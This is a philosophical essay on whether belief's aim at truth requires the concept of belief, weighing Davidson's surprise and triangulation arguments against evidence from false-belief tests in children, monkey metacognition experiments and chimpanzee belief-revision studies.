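# Does being truth-directed require possessing the concept of belief?

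## What it means to say that belief aims at truth

To believe something, in the sense that interests philosophers of mind, is to take it to be so, as when someone believes that it is raining. Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth, meaning that a belief has some special relation to the truth of its content, closer than a daydream or a working assumption has. They disagree about what this relation is and about what a believer must be able to think in order to have it. A juror who asks herself whether to believe a witness is thinking about a belief as a belief. A toddler probably cannot do this, yet toddlers seem to believe many things. The question is whether the toddler's beliefs aim at truth in the way the juror's do, or whether that requires the concept of belief, meaning the ability to think of a state, one's own or another's, as a belief that can be true or false.

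Belief's special relation to truth is easiest to see when several people take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as that the bridge is closed. A driver believes it and turns round. A traffic planner assumes it during a meeting to see where the cars would go. A novelist imagines it while working out a chase. All three regard the proposition as true in some way, whereas someone who merely wants the bridge closed regards it as something to be made true. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) call regarding a proposition as true in any way "acceptance", so believing, assuming and imagining are all ways of accepting.

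Now suppose that the bridge is open. The driver has made a mistake, even if the detour turns out to be pleasant, but the planner and the novelist have not. In a starker example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, there is nothing defective in imagining that snow is black, but there is something wrong with believing it. Imagining and supposing can succeed in other ways. Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, observes that an imagining can be a complete success because it is gratifying or revealing, and that one can suppose that one's house has an extension in order to work out how desirable the house would then be.

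The contrast holds even for acceptances very close to belief. Shah and Velleman describe someone who adds up a long column of numbers, gets 1,234, and wants to check the sum before believing it. She accepts the total as a hypothesis and would act on it if she had to. If it proves false, she has broken no rule by accepting it, because people adopt hypotheses to test them and would learn little if they never adopted a false one. She goes wrong only if she keeps it once it is clearly false. If she had instead believed the false total, her belief would have been incorrect from the start.

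Velleman thinks that belief cannot instead be distinguished by what it makes people do. The course handout *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011) presents his definition of accepting a proposition as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires and wishes if the proposition were true. A child who imagines that she is an elephant, and wishes for a drink, moves her arm like a trunk towards a chair that she imagines is a pail of water. Her imagining moves her much as a belief would. Adults who imagine a bear on the table, however, do not run. Velleman replies that they also believe that there is no bear, and that this belief counteracts the imagining. This reply is not wholly satisfying, because it requires beliefs to combine with desires in a way that imaginings usually do not, which is the sort of difference he denies. Some philosophers do define belief by its role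 in action and reasoning, and see no need for a further relation to truth. They still need to explain why the driver is mistaken and the planner is not.

### Williams's slogan

The British philosopher Bernard Williams coined the phrase "beliefs aim at truth" in *Deciding to believe*, a 1973 essay about whether anyone can adopt a belief by an act of will. He set aside religious and moral convictions and considered factual beliefs, such as the belief that the substance in front of one is salt. He meant three things by the phrase. First, people assess beliefs as true or false, which they don't do with many other psychological states. Second, to believe that it is raining is to believe that "it is raining" is true. Third, saying "I believe that it is raining" is generally a qualified way of claiming that it is raining, which is why "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't" sounds absurd.

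These features do little to single out belief. The course handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) points out that an imagining can also be true or false, and that to imagine that it is raining is likewise to imagine that this is true. The remark about saying "I believe" looks like at most a consequence of belief's relation to truth, and it does not explain why a speaker who says "She believes that it is raining" makes no such claim. Another objection to equating believing something with believing it true is that a person who lacks the concept of truth might believe something without believing it true. This objection is related to the worry about the toddler, and it arose from the slogan's original meaning.

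Williams held that animals without language have only "beliefs in a somewhat impoverished sense", because he took assertion to be the most basic way of expressing a belief. He also imagined a machine whose states could be true or false, were based on evidence and were expressed in assertions. The machine had no will, so it could not choose to assert anything insincerely. Williams would credit it with something like knowledge but not something like belief. His objection was that it could not lie, and he did not fault it for being unable to think about its beliefs.

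### Evidence, correctness and aims

Later writers changed the slogan's meaning, using it to refer to a single feature that sets belief apart from other kinds of acceptance. "Truth-directed" is a convenient neutral word for having that feature, whatever it turns out to be. Three candidates for the feature recur in their work.

One meaning is that evidence regulates belief. A state is regulated for truth if processes that respond to evidence at least partly control how it is formed, kept and dropped. The driver who sees lorries crossing the bridge stops believing that it is closed, while the planner carries on assuming it until the meeting ends. Whether a state is regulated in this way is a descriptive question that a psychologist could study. The control need only be partial, because beliefs influenced by wishful thinking are still beliefs.

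The aim can also be understood as a standard of correctness, the truth norm, according to which a belief is correct if and only if its content is true. This norm concerns how beliefs ought to be. False beliefs are not counterexamples to it because, as McHugh and Whiting stress in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, being subject to a norm differs from satisfying it. For example, a chess player who moves a rook diagonally is still subject to the rules of chess.

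The remaining candidate takes the word "aim" more literally. In *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief*, Velleman allows two ways of having the aim. A person may intend to accept a proposition only if it is true, and let that intention control whether she accepts it. Or a system within her may control what she accepts, one that natural selection, education or both have designed to make her accept truths. Getting her to accept truths is then the system's proper function. A trait or state's proper function is what it is supposed to do, as determined by the effects for which it was selected, learned or designed. Velleman needs such systems because people form most of their beliefs automatically, by looking and remembering, without trying to find the truth.

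In ordinary beliefs, an aim at truth, a standard of truth and regulation by evidence usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but they can occur separately. A liar's assertion is incorrect if false, like any assertion, but the liar wants it to be false, so it has the standard without the aim. Owens uses this case to show that a standard of correctness need not come from anyone's purpose. He thinks that guessing, by contrast, does aim at truth. A contestant who stands to win a million dollars for saying whether the world's population exceeds seven billion tries to guess correctly, and her guess fails as a guess if it is false. It can be sensible for her to guess even with no evidence, because she cannot win by staying silent. Her guess then has the aim and the standard, but there is no evidence to regulate it. It is also not a belief, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to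 define belief by its aim or its standard alone.

Evidence-guided acceptance is also not always belief. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* collects objections from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who imagines a history teacher telling a pupil to picture the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil intends to imagine only what happened, and corrects the scene as the facts require. A wrong detail breaks the teacher's instruction, but it would be fine to imagine in a different lesson. So the imagining aims at truth and is regulated accordingly, but the standard of truth comes from the exercise, not from the kind of state it is. Velleman's defender can reply that the pupil is only forming mental images and does not accept anything. That may be right about the images, but it is less convincing about a thought the pupil may also have, that the cavalry charged too late.

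A belief-forming mechanism may also have a function other than following the evidence. Evolution may have disposed people to see predators where there are none, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed leopard. Accuracy is not the function of such a mechanism, or not its only function, but the belief that a leopard is near is still incorrect if the shape is a log. Velleman answers that such beliefs also respond to signs of truth, however imperfectly, and that partial regulation is enough. Rosen objects with a case in which creatures live in a world that came into being fifteen years ago and form beliefs automatically, though nothing designed their cognitive systems. Velleman could only deny that they have beliefs, or perhaps say that fifteen years of learning gave their cognitive systems a function. The example works best against those who think that only natural selection confers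 functions.

Velleman once held that belief's standard of correctness follows from its aim. A goal does set a standard of success, since someone who tries to accept only truths fails if she accepts a falsehood. But the inference weakens once the "aim" includes mechanisms that track truth without anyone's intending it. Shah and Velleman gave it up because how an attitude is regulated does not necessarily settle how it ought to turn out. Others drop the metaphor of an aim altogether. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* defends the view that evidence of truth constrains belief without giving it an aim.

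### The concept of belief and the nature of belief

Even if beliefs do fall under the truth norm, one can still ask whether the norm belongs to the concept of belief or to belief itself. Water is the usual illustration of the difference. Water is by nature H2O, and no liquid with another composition could be water. But being H2O is not part of the concept of water, since people thought about water perfectly well for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemistry. Being unmarried, by contrast, is part of the concept of a bachelor, and someone who thinks a bachelor might have a wife has not understood the word.

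Conceptualism holds that the truth norm is part of the concept of belief, so the norm guides only those who think of their own states as beliefs. Shah and Velleman defend it chiefly as an explanation of transparency, the fact that when we ask whether to believe something, we end up asking whether it is true. Essentialism holds that truth-directedness is part of what a belief is, whether or not the believer can think about beliefs. Ralph Wedgwood is the best-known defender of essentialism about the norm of truth. Many philosophers hold both views, as McHugh and Whiting note, but neither view entails the other.

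The water example shows why essentialism does not entail conceptualism. The truth norm could be essential to belief even if competent users of the concept had never noticed it and philosophers had to discover it by argument. It is harder to see why conceptualism does not entail essentialism, but the concept of a weed helps. To classify a plant as a weed is partly to regard it as unwelcome, but being unwelcome is not part of a dandelion's nature. Shah and Velleman treat correctness in a broadly similar way. Classifying an acceptance as a belief involves holding it to the standard of truth, but a creature can have the state without holding it to any standard. They write that an acceptance its owner does not hold to that standard fails to be a belief in the owner's eyes, which is not the same as failing to be one "in the eyes of the universe".

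The gap between conceptualism and essentialism depends on what conceptualists think the concept of belief contributes. If the concept described beliefs as subject to a norm, as the concept of a bachelor describes men as unmarried, then anything that fell under the concept would be subject to the norm, including the toddler's beliefs. Conceptualism would then be much closer to essentialism, but still distinct from it, because a feature that every belief must have need not be part of what makes it a belief. So conceptualists who want to deny that the norm is part of the toddler's thinking, and perhaps that it applies to the toddler's beliefs, have a reason to treat "correct" as expressing a stance rather than a description.

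### Four questions and four cases

The question of whether truth-directedness requires the concept of belief therefore combines four questions. Must a creature or system possess the concept (a) to have beliefs at all, (b) to have states that are regulated for truth, (c) to be subject to the truth norm, or (d) to be guided by that norm?

The answer may depend on whether the question is about having beliefs or about their being regulated for truth. Donald Davidson held that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. Shah and Velleman disagree, and call toddlers and lower animals "believers unwittingly". They add that a child needs a fair stock of beliefs before she can have the concept of belief, because conceiving of a state as regulated for truth requires already believing that some methods lead to truth. Regulation for truth requires even less than having beliefs does, since perception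 can correct a state without its owner knowing that there is anything to correct.

It is harder to say whether being subject to the norm requires the concept of belief, because adults can apply the norm on a child's behalf. Shah and Velleman hold that nobody may hold a subject to a standard he has no disposition to meet, but a toddler whose acceptances respond to evidence has such a disposition. Whether she then falls under the norm, or adults merely treat her as if she did, is a separate question. Being guided by the norm seems to require the most of the believer, since following a rule means doing what one does because of the rule, and not just conforming to it by luck or by build. Even this is less clear than it looks, because McHugh and Whiting mention a looser notion on which a norm guides someone if her having internalised it explains how she forms beliefs, even though it never figures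 in her reasoning. The question is then how much thought about belief it takes to internalise the norm.

Four simple cases give these questions something to bite on.

A chimpanzee watches a keeper put a banana in the left of two boxes and opens that box after the keeper leaves. If it had seen the keeper move the banana to the other box, it would have opened that one instead. Some state of the animal tracks where the food is and changes with what the animal sees. The chimpanzee can choose a box without thinking about that state or comparing it with anything.

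A toddler looks for her toy rabbit under the cushion where she last saw it, finds nothing, and looks behind the sofa. She has replaced one belief about where the rabbit is with another. She may well be surprised that it was missing, but being surprised is not the same as thinking that she had believed something false.

A juror weighing testimony is guided by the truth norm if anyone is. She hears a neighbour testify that the defendant was at home all evening. She likes the neighbour and would be glad to acquit, but when she asks herself whether she should believe him, she finds that she has to consider whether the defendant was at home. She thinks about how well the neighbour could see the door and what the other witnesses said. She can distinguish believing the alibi from assuming it for the sake of argument, and if a photograph later shows the defendant across town, she can say that her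 belief was wrong.

Suppose someone asks a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, which city is the capital of Australia, and it prints "Canberra". If the prompt also contains a document that names Sydney as the capital, the answer may change, which might be a response to evidence or only to nearby words. We would first have to decide what to assess, because the printed answer is at most an assertion, and a belief would have to be some state inside the model that helps to produce it. The model can also print "I believe it is Canberra", but this does not show that it represents any of its own states as a belief, because people often write that phrase in the kind of text on which such models train.

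## Whether having any belief requires the concept of belief

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature cannot believe anything unless it has the concept of belief. If he was right, there are no believers who lack the concept, so the question of whether their beliefs could aim at truth does not arise. A toddler who cannot yet think of her own state as a belief would have no beliefs about where her rabbit is, though she would behave as if she did.

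Davidson gave two versions of the argument. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he claimed that nobody can have a belief without understanding that one can be mistaken, and that people acquire this understanding only by interpreting one another's speech. "Rational Animals" (1982), reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), keeps this idea but approaches it through surprise. Davidson imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and being surprised to find no coin. He held that surprise, unlike being startled, requires a prior belief, and that merely losing that belief is not enough. He must also notice that what he now believes differs from what he believed before, and so come to think that his earlier belief was false. That thought is a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief.

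The argument has four premises:

1. Anything that has beliefs can be surprised.
2. Being surprised involves noticing that something one believed was false.
3. Noticing this requires the concept of belief.
4. Having the concept of belief requires a language.

Together, the premises imply that only creatures with a language have beliefs. The conclusion that belief requires the concept of belief follows from just the premises about surprise and noticing one's error, so it could be true even if some creature without a language had the concept.

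Davidson claimed that beliefs come in large sets, and that nobody could have a large enough set without sometimes feeling a surprise that includes the thought that they were wrong. He was inclined to believe that every surprise includes this thought, but he did not insist on it. Nor did he think that believers are always thinking about their beliefs.

Davidson defended the idea that beliefs come in large sets with an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm found it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asked whether, if the oak is also the oldest tree nearby, the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree nearby. He could make little sense of the question. He also doubted that a dog could believe of anything that it was a tree,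 since this seems to require many other beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. But he admitted that these points suggest only that there can't be much thought without language. Adina Roskies criticizes them more strongly in *Davidson on Believers* (2015). Roskies argues that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, it would not follow that beliefs need language, unless only language could have definite content. Roskies adds that people's beliefs may not always have definite content.

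Davidson argued that we can explain animals' behaviour well by crediting them with beliefs without this showing that they have any. Someone who knew no engineering might be justified in explaining the path of a heat-seeking missile by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, but they would be wrong. Davidson allowed that many animals behave far more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better way to explain what they do. So he looked for something that belief requires and that only language can supply, and he settled on the concept of belief.

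### Surprise about the coin and surprise about the belief

The main objection is that the surprise may be entirely about the coin. When Davidson empties his pocket, he stops thinking that there is a coin in it and starts thinking that there isn't. The two thoughts conflict, and he may stop and stare, but both are about the pocket. He can even think that the coin must have been missing all morning, which is a thought about the pocket's past and not about his own. The toddler who looks under the cushion and finds no rabbit is in the same position. Some process in her has to compare what she expected with what she sees and correct the expectation, but this can happen without her thinking about the expectation or the perception.

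Davidson could reply that a reaction of this sort is not yet surprise, because real surprise includes the thought that one was wrong. Surprise in that sense does require the concept of belief, but a creature might have beliefs and never be surprised. The coin example is persuasive because anyone who believes the coin is there will presumably react to its absence, but it gives us no reason to think that anyone who reacts can also reflect on having been wrong. If surprise is instead just a reaction to a failed expectation, having beliefs may well involve surprise, but surprise doesn't require the concept of belief. The argument needs a single meaning of "surprise" that makes it plausible both that all believers can be surprised and that surprise requires the concept of belief, and Davidson does not supply one.

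The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a superdog from another planet, who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur heats a piece of metal and hammers it, but it will not bend. He tries again, paces about, and sits staring for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much larger fire, and succeeds. Weiss concluded that Arthur had been reflecting on his own beliefs. Davidson complained that Weiss's description begged the question, but agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he must have had reflective thoughts. It is hard to see why surprise would require them, since Arthur's problem is how to soften the metal, and he could spend all fifteen minutes thinking about metal and fire.

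Infants react to failed expectations long before they speak. Roskies cites a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, who showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer at one toy than at two. They were not just startled, since a single toy is startling only if one expects two. Other researchers have found similar reactions in monkeys. Roskies concludes that surprise does not require language, though she notes that Susan Carey has more recently questioned how to interpret some of these studies.

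She also thinks that such an infant may have the concept of belief in a minimal sense. The infant pictures two toys, sees only one, and trusts what it sees over what it pictured, so "we might say" that it has a concept of reality and distinguishes reality from belief. This is too generous, because a system that lets perception overrule expectation is regulated for truth, at least in part, but need not have any idea that expectations can be false. If trusting one's eyes were enough for having the concept of belief, Davidson's claim that belief requires the concept would be easy to accept, and it would no longer imply that toddlers, dogs and chimpanzees lack beliefs.

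### Objective truth and triangulation

Diana Couto, in *Can There be Thought Without Words?* (2022), notes that Davidson seems to drop surprise in later papers and to rest his case directly on the concept of belief. This gives him a reply to the coin objection that does not mention surprise. Davidson's *Externalisms* describes beliefs as objective, meaning that they are true or false and that, with few exceptions, their truth or falsity does not depend on us. "Rational Animals" adds that a believer must grasp this. An animal can tell colours apart, learn from experience and find more food as a result, but Davidson says that none of this, however successful by his standards, shows that the animal can contrast what it believes with what is the case. We say that a chimpanzee made a mistake when it opens an empty box, but it may simply respond one way now and another way later, with no idea that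 either response was wrong.

Davidson thought that getting the idea of being wrong requires what he called triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object. Suppose a learner points at a bird and asks what it is, and her teacher answers, "A cormorant." Many things help cause the learner's response, including the light that reaches her and the stimulation of her eyes, but the teacher's eyes receive different light. The bird is the cause they share, so it is what they are talking about. Each can also see how the other responds to it, which gives them a way to tell when one of them is wrong. Davidson compared a solitary creature to a person bolted to the ground, who could tell what direction things were in but not how far away they were. Someone who can move can work out the distance by taking bearings from two places. In this analogy, the two thinkers are at the two places,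 and language is the line between them.

Davidson's idea of triangulation is meant to explain how thoughts can be about particular things and how thinkers get the idea of objective truth. Neither explanation answers the objection. Suppose that a thought can be about an eagle only if two creatures respond to the eagle and to each other. Two monkeys that see the same eagle and notice each other's alarm meet this condition without thinking about anyone's beliefs. Davidson would say that they still lack a shared concept of truth, without which it makes no sense to say that they have beliefs. But this reply assumes that belief requires such a concept, which the objection disputes.

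If the idea of objective truth came only from talking to others, that would support the premise that the concept of belief requires language, but it would not show that belief requires the concept. The point about language is also doubtful, because Davidson wrote that he did not know how to show that communication is the only source of the idea, and he offered the analogy of a person bolted to the ground "in place of an argument". Roskies adds that creatures might triangulate by acting together without speaking, and that a teacher's responses can't teach a learner that there is an external world unless she already takes the teacher to be part of one.

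Davidson needed a reason to think that a state can be false only if its owner understands that it can be. On the face of it, a belief is false when the world is not as the belief represents it, whatever its owner understands. A map can be wrong too, though Davidson would rightly say that it has meaning only because people made it and read it. A chimpanzee's expectation that the banana is in the left box doesn't get its meaning that way. Davidson might answer that the expectation has no definite meaning, but then he is relying on the argument about the dog and the oak, which he conceded is not a proof.

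Couto reads Davidson as claiming only that we could never confirm that animals think, not that they don't. On this reading, too many different sets of beliefs would explain what an animal does, and without speech we couldn't tell which, if any, it has. This position is easier to defend, but much less relevant to whether believing requires the concept of belief, since an animal might have beliefs that we could never verify. The reading also fits awkwardly with "Rational Animals", where Davidson's stated thesis, that "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language", is about the creature rather than our evidence.

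### False-belief tests in young children

Children are a harder case for Davidson than dogs are, because they start to talk long before they can pass the standard test of whether someone understands belief, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. In one of their two stories, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate. To answer correctly, the child has to see that Maxi will act on his belief, even though it is now false. None of the children aged three to four answered correctly in both stories, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

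If having the concept of belief requires passing this test, then most three-year-olds lack it. Yet three-year-olds talk fluently about where things are. Roskies gives the example of a child who says, "I think the ball is under the bed." "I think" may only express uncertainty here, but it would be strange to deny that the child believes the ball is under the bed, especially if she then crawls under it. Davidson would have to deny that she has this belief or say that a child can have the concept of belief and still fail the test. He admitted that we have no good vocabulary for describing how an infant without thoughts becomes a child with them. But a three-year-old does not seem to be a borderline case of someone who can believe that a ball is under a bed.

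A more promising reply is that children have the concept but fail the test for other reasons. The child must follow a story, understand a question about it, and resist pointing to where she knows the chocolate is. A child who understood Maxi might still fail at any of these. So psychologists looked for tests that require no answer. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported one in 2005. Fifteen-month-old infants watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. In some trials the toy then moved to the other box when she could not see it. The infants looked longer when she later reached into the box she believed was empty, even if the toy was really in it. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected her to act on her belief, whether it was true or false.

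Roskies argues that Davidson's view is in trouble whenever children acquire the concept of belief. If the older tests are right about the age, then talkative three-year-olds have beliefs without the concept. If Onishi and Baillargeon are right, infants who can barely speak have the concept, so it does not require much language. The second possibility depends on results that have become less secure since she wrote.

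However, infants might succeed without thinking about beliefs at all. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that a participant could pass some of these tests by tracking only whether the other person knows something or is ignorant of it. An infant who registers that the woman did not see the toy move need not attribute to her a belief that the toy is still in the first box. Davidson's argument is about false belief, which is a state that represents the world incorrectly, whereas ignorance is just the absence of a state.

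The results have also been hard to reproduce. Much of this work measures anticipatory looking, using a camera to track whether a child looks towards where a person is about to go. Earlier studies had found that two-year-olds and adults looked towards where a person falsely believed an object to be. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, tried to reproduce the effect and failed with both groups. Since adults plainly understand false beliefs, this failure casts at least as much doubt on the test as on toddlers' understanding of false beliefs.

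ManyBabies 2, a collaboration among many laboratories, began with the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis et al., 2025) reports its results for 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The adults' eye movements differed depending on whether the person they were watching knew where something was. The toddlers' eye movements did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where a person's goal would take her. The researchers do not claim that toddlers cannot tell knowledge from ignorance, because they might be able to do so without showing it in this task. Nor does the study refute Onishi and Baillargeon's findings, since it used a different method and did not test false beliefs. But if so large a study does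 not detect even sensitivity to ignorance, one should be cautious about crediting toddlers with the concept of false belief because of where they look.

Studies that don't rely on anticipatory looking are more encouraging. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers evaluated characters by their intentions, even when a character's false belief about a toy's location kept the action from turning out well. PsyPost's *18-month-olds tailor communication to others' knowledge, new study finds* describes an experiment in which infants communicated differently with an experimenter who was wrong about something, apparently to correct her. Correcting someone comes closer to treating her as mistaken than staring does, although the infant might just be pointing out an object's location to an adult who seems not to have noticed it.

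The doubts about the infant studies only partly support Davidson. They make it more plausible that children acquire the concept of belief late and with the help of language, as he thought. But the later they acquire it, the more years they spend talking, searching and changing their minds without it, and the harder it is to claim that they had no beliefs during those years.

### Monkeys that decline a test

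Understanding other people's mistakes is one way of having the concept of belief. Another is to think about one's own state of mind, and some animals appear to do something like this when they are unsure. In 2001 Robert Hampton published an experiment with two rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a picture on a screen and, after a delay, could either take a memory test or decline it. The test was to pick out that picture from among several others. A correct choice earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining the test earned an ordinary food pellet, which monkeys like less. On some trials the monkey had to take the test.

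Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* reports that the monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on those they could not avoid. If they had been declining at random, they would have done equally well on both. They also had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so they could not have been reacting to a set of pictures that looked difficult. They declined more often when Hampton left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember. Something in each monkey evidently varied with how well it remembered the picture and affected whether it took the test.

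Peter Carruthers, in *Meta-cognition in Animals: A Skeptical Look* (2008), argues that experiments of this kind do not show animals thinking about their own minds. Beliefs and desires vary in strength, and an animal does what its strongest combination of them favours. A monkey that remembers the picture strongly also strongly expects a peanut if it takes the test. If its memory is faint, it expects the peanut only weakly, so it declines and takes the certain pellet. When the options are nearly balanced, the animal may hesitate and feel anxious, and it may have learned to escape that feeling by declining the test. This explanation requires the monkey to have attitudes about peanuts, pellets and pictures, but not about its own memory.

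The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks this explanation leaves something out. In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), she argues that a monkey in such an experiment does assess its own mental performance, but through feelings rather than thoughts about its mental states. How quickly or easily a memory comes to mind predicts whether it is accurate. A feeling of confidence or uncertainty can carry this information and guide what the animal does next, much as a climber can judge from a feeling of effort whether she can hold on, without having a theory of muscles. In Proust's view, the monkey monitors its memory without representing it as a memory, or as anything that could be true or false.

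Carruthers and Proust disagree partly about the word "metacognition", which Carruthers reserves for thinking about thinking and Proust also applies to control by feelings. They also disagree about the facts. Carruthers thinks the strength of the monkey's expectations about the world is enough to explain its choice, whereas Proust thinks the monkey also has a signal whose function is to indicate how well its own mind is working. If monkeys sensibly used the option to decline in an entirely new task, without further training, it would be difficult to explain their behaviour by habits learned in the old one. That result would favour Proust's view over an explanation in terms of training, but it would not show that the monkeys have the concept of belief, because the feeling that guided them in the old task could also arise in the new one.

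On either Carruthers's or Proust's account, a monkey can decline the test without thinking that it might have a false belief, so Hampton's experiment does not show that monkeys satisfy Davidson's requirement. It does show that a creature's behaviour can depend on how reliable its own memory is. Carruthers and Proust can each explain this without supposing that the creature has the concept of belief, though neither can rule out that the monkeys have it. *Animal Minds* (1998), a doctoral dissertation, argues against Davidson that a creature without language could in principle have beliefs about its own beliefs and show this in its behaviour. It is difficult, however, to find behaviour that cannot be explained more simply, without such beliefs.

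### Chimpanzees that reconsider their evidence

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues claim to have found such behaviour in a series of experiments reported in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (*Science*, 2025). They gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where a reward was. The chimpanzees kept to their first choice when the evidence against it was weaker than the evidence for it, and changed when it was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicted. The researchers conclude that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process".

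A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), describes four experiments of this kind. In two of them, 15 chimpanzees looked for food in one of two places. They received evidence for one place and chose, then received evidence for the other and chose again. In both experiments, they were more likely to change their minds when the weaker evidence came first (χ² = 14.03 and χ² = 20.52, both p < .001). A chimpanzee that simply followed the latest evidence would have switched equally often in either order.

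Another experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, is more relevant to Davidson because it removed the reason for a choice without giving a reason for the alternative. In one version, a chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass and chose that place. The experimenter then revealed either a clear screen or a screen with a picture of an apple on it, which meant the chimpanzee might have seen only the picture. In another version, the chimpanzee chose a place because something there rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched significantly more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < .001), and equally so for sights and sounds. Disappointment at the revealed object doesn't explain the difference, since a leaf is no more edible than a stone.

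Hanna Schleihauf, who led the *Science* study, told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness to reasons means "you're really aware why you hold certain beliefs", and that changing one's mind when a reason is defeated is evidence of it. A person in the experiment might think that she believed the food was there because of the rattle, and that the rattle no longer supports her belief. But she could also think only about the box, reasoning that something rattled, that stones rattle, and that there is a stone inside, so the noise is not evidence of food. This reasoning about causes is sophisticated and requires her to remember the noise, but she never has to think about what she believes.

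Suppose a chimpanzee is choosing between two boxes, one of which contains food. A rattle from the left box is three times as likely if the food is there as if it is on the right, and a glimpse of food on the right favours the right box by ten to one. If the boxes started level and the clues are independent, the two clues together make the odds ten to three in favour of the right. A chimpanzee that chose the left after hearing the rattle should therefore switch when it glimpses the food, and one that had the glimpse first should stay with the right when it hears the rattle. If it has heard only the rattle and then sees a stone that fully explains the noise, the odds fall from three to one back to even, so it has no more reason to choose left than right. The calculation concerns only boxes, food, noises and stones. A creature that behaves as if it had done the calculation may be tracking nothing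 else, so fitting a model of rational revision does not show that it represents its beliefs as beliefs.

In the abstract's remaining experiment, a competitor chose the opposite of what the chimpanzee had chosen. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even if it could not see what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did (z = 2.02, p = .043). This result is weaker than the others, and the two conditions differ in whether the chimpanzee had evidence as well as in whether the competitor did. A chimpanzee without evidence of its own might change its mind more easily whatever the competitor had seen. Even if chimpanzees do take account of what a competitor has seen, they may be tracking only knowledge and ignorance. Roskies reports that earlier research found that monkeys and chimpanzees can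 track these, but found no sign that they understand misrepresentation.

A more direct test of the concept of belief would give the chimpanzee a reason to doubt itself without telling it anything new about the boxes. For example, the chimpanzee might first learn that one pair of goggles makes empty boxes look full, then choose a box without realizing it is wearing that pair, and find out afterward. It could still reason about goggles and appearances instead of beliefs. This may be a general problem for experiments without language, since any reason to doubt a belief is also a fact about the world that the animal could respond to directly.

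These experiments give good evidence that chimpanzees' mental states are regulated for truth in a fairly demanding way. A chimpanzee's expectations depend on how strong its evidence is and change when something undermines that evidence. A toddler who searches behind the sofa after finding nothing under the cushion shows a simpler form of this ability. It is natural to call such states beliefs, because they represent how things are, combine with what the creature wants, and change in response to evidence. None of the studies requires us to assume that the creature thinks of them as beliefs.

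Davidson could accept all of this and still refuse to call the states beliefs. In a 1997 essay that Couto quotes, he compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow, and says that "neither apparatus nor organism masters a concept in the process". We can correct a creature's behaviour without teaching it that the behaviour was incorrect. Couto applies the point to young vervet monkeys, which give alarm calls for the wrong animals and become more accurate as older monkeys respond. She says we cannot tell whether they recognise their errors or only adapt, and that a believer must be able to follow a rule, knowing that it is doing so and could do otherwise.

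The bathtub comparison shows that a creature can improve without understanding that it was wrong, but not that such a creature has no beliefs. Being guided by the truth norm, as the juror is when she asks whether she should believe the neighbour, plausibly requires knowing that one is following a rule. It is much less plausible that expecting to find a banana in a box or a coin in a pocket requires this. Shah and Velleman, who say that toddlers and animals believe "unwittingly", require the concept of belief for being guided by the norm but not for having beliefs.

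## The conceptualist account of the truth norm

When the juror asks whether to believe the neighbour's alibi, she finds herself asking whether the defendant was at home. Shah and Velleman use the term doxastic deliberation for reasoning like hers, which aims to settle whether to believe something. Only truth matters in such reasoning, and they argue that the best explanation is that the concept of belief contains the truth norm. Nishi Shah made this argument in "How Truth Governs Belief" (2003), and he and Velleman developed and defended it two years later.

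### Transparency

Shah gave an example in the comments on *Inquiry and Deliberation* (2005), a blog post that criticises his view. Someone tells him that a train gets into Amherst at two o'clock, and he wonders whether to believe it. He immediately starts wondering whether the train does get in at two, so he looks at the timetable. Once he concludes that it does, he believes it, without also having to reason that it would be good to believe the truth about the train.

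Shah and Velleman call this transparency. For any proposition p, the question whether to believe that p inevitably gives way to the question whether p. Supposing and imagining are not transparent in this way. The juror may be certain that the defendant was out and still have a good reason to suppose that he was at home, perhaps to see whether the neighbour's story is coherent.

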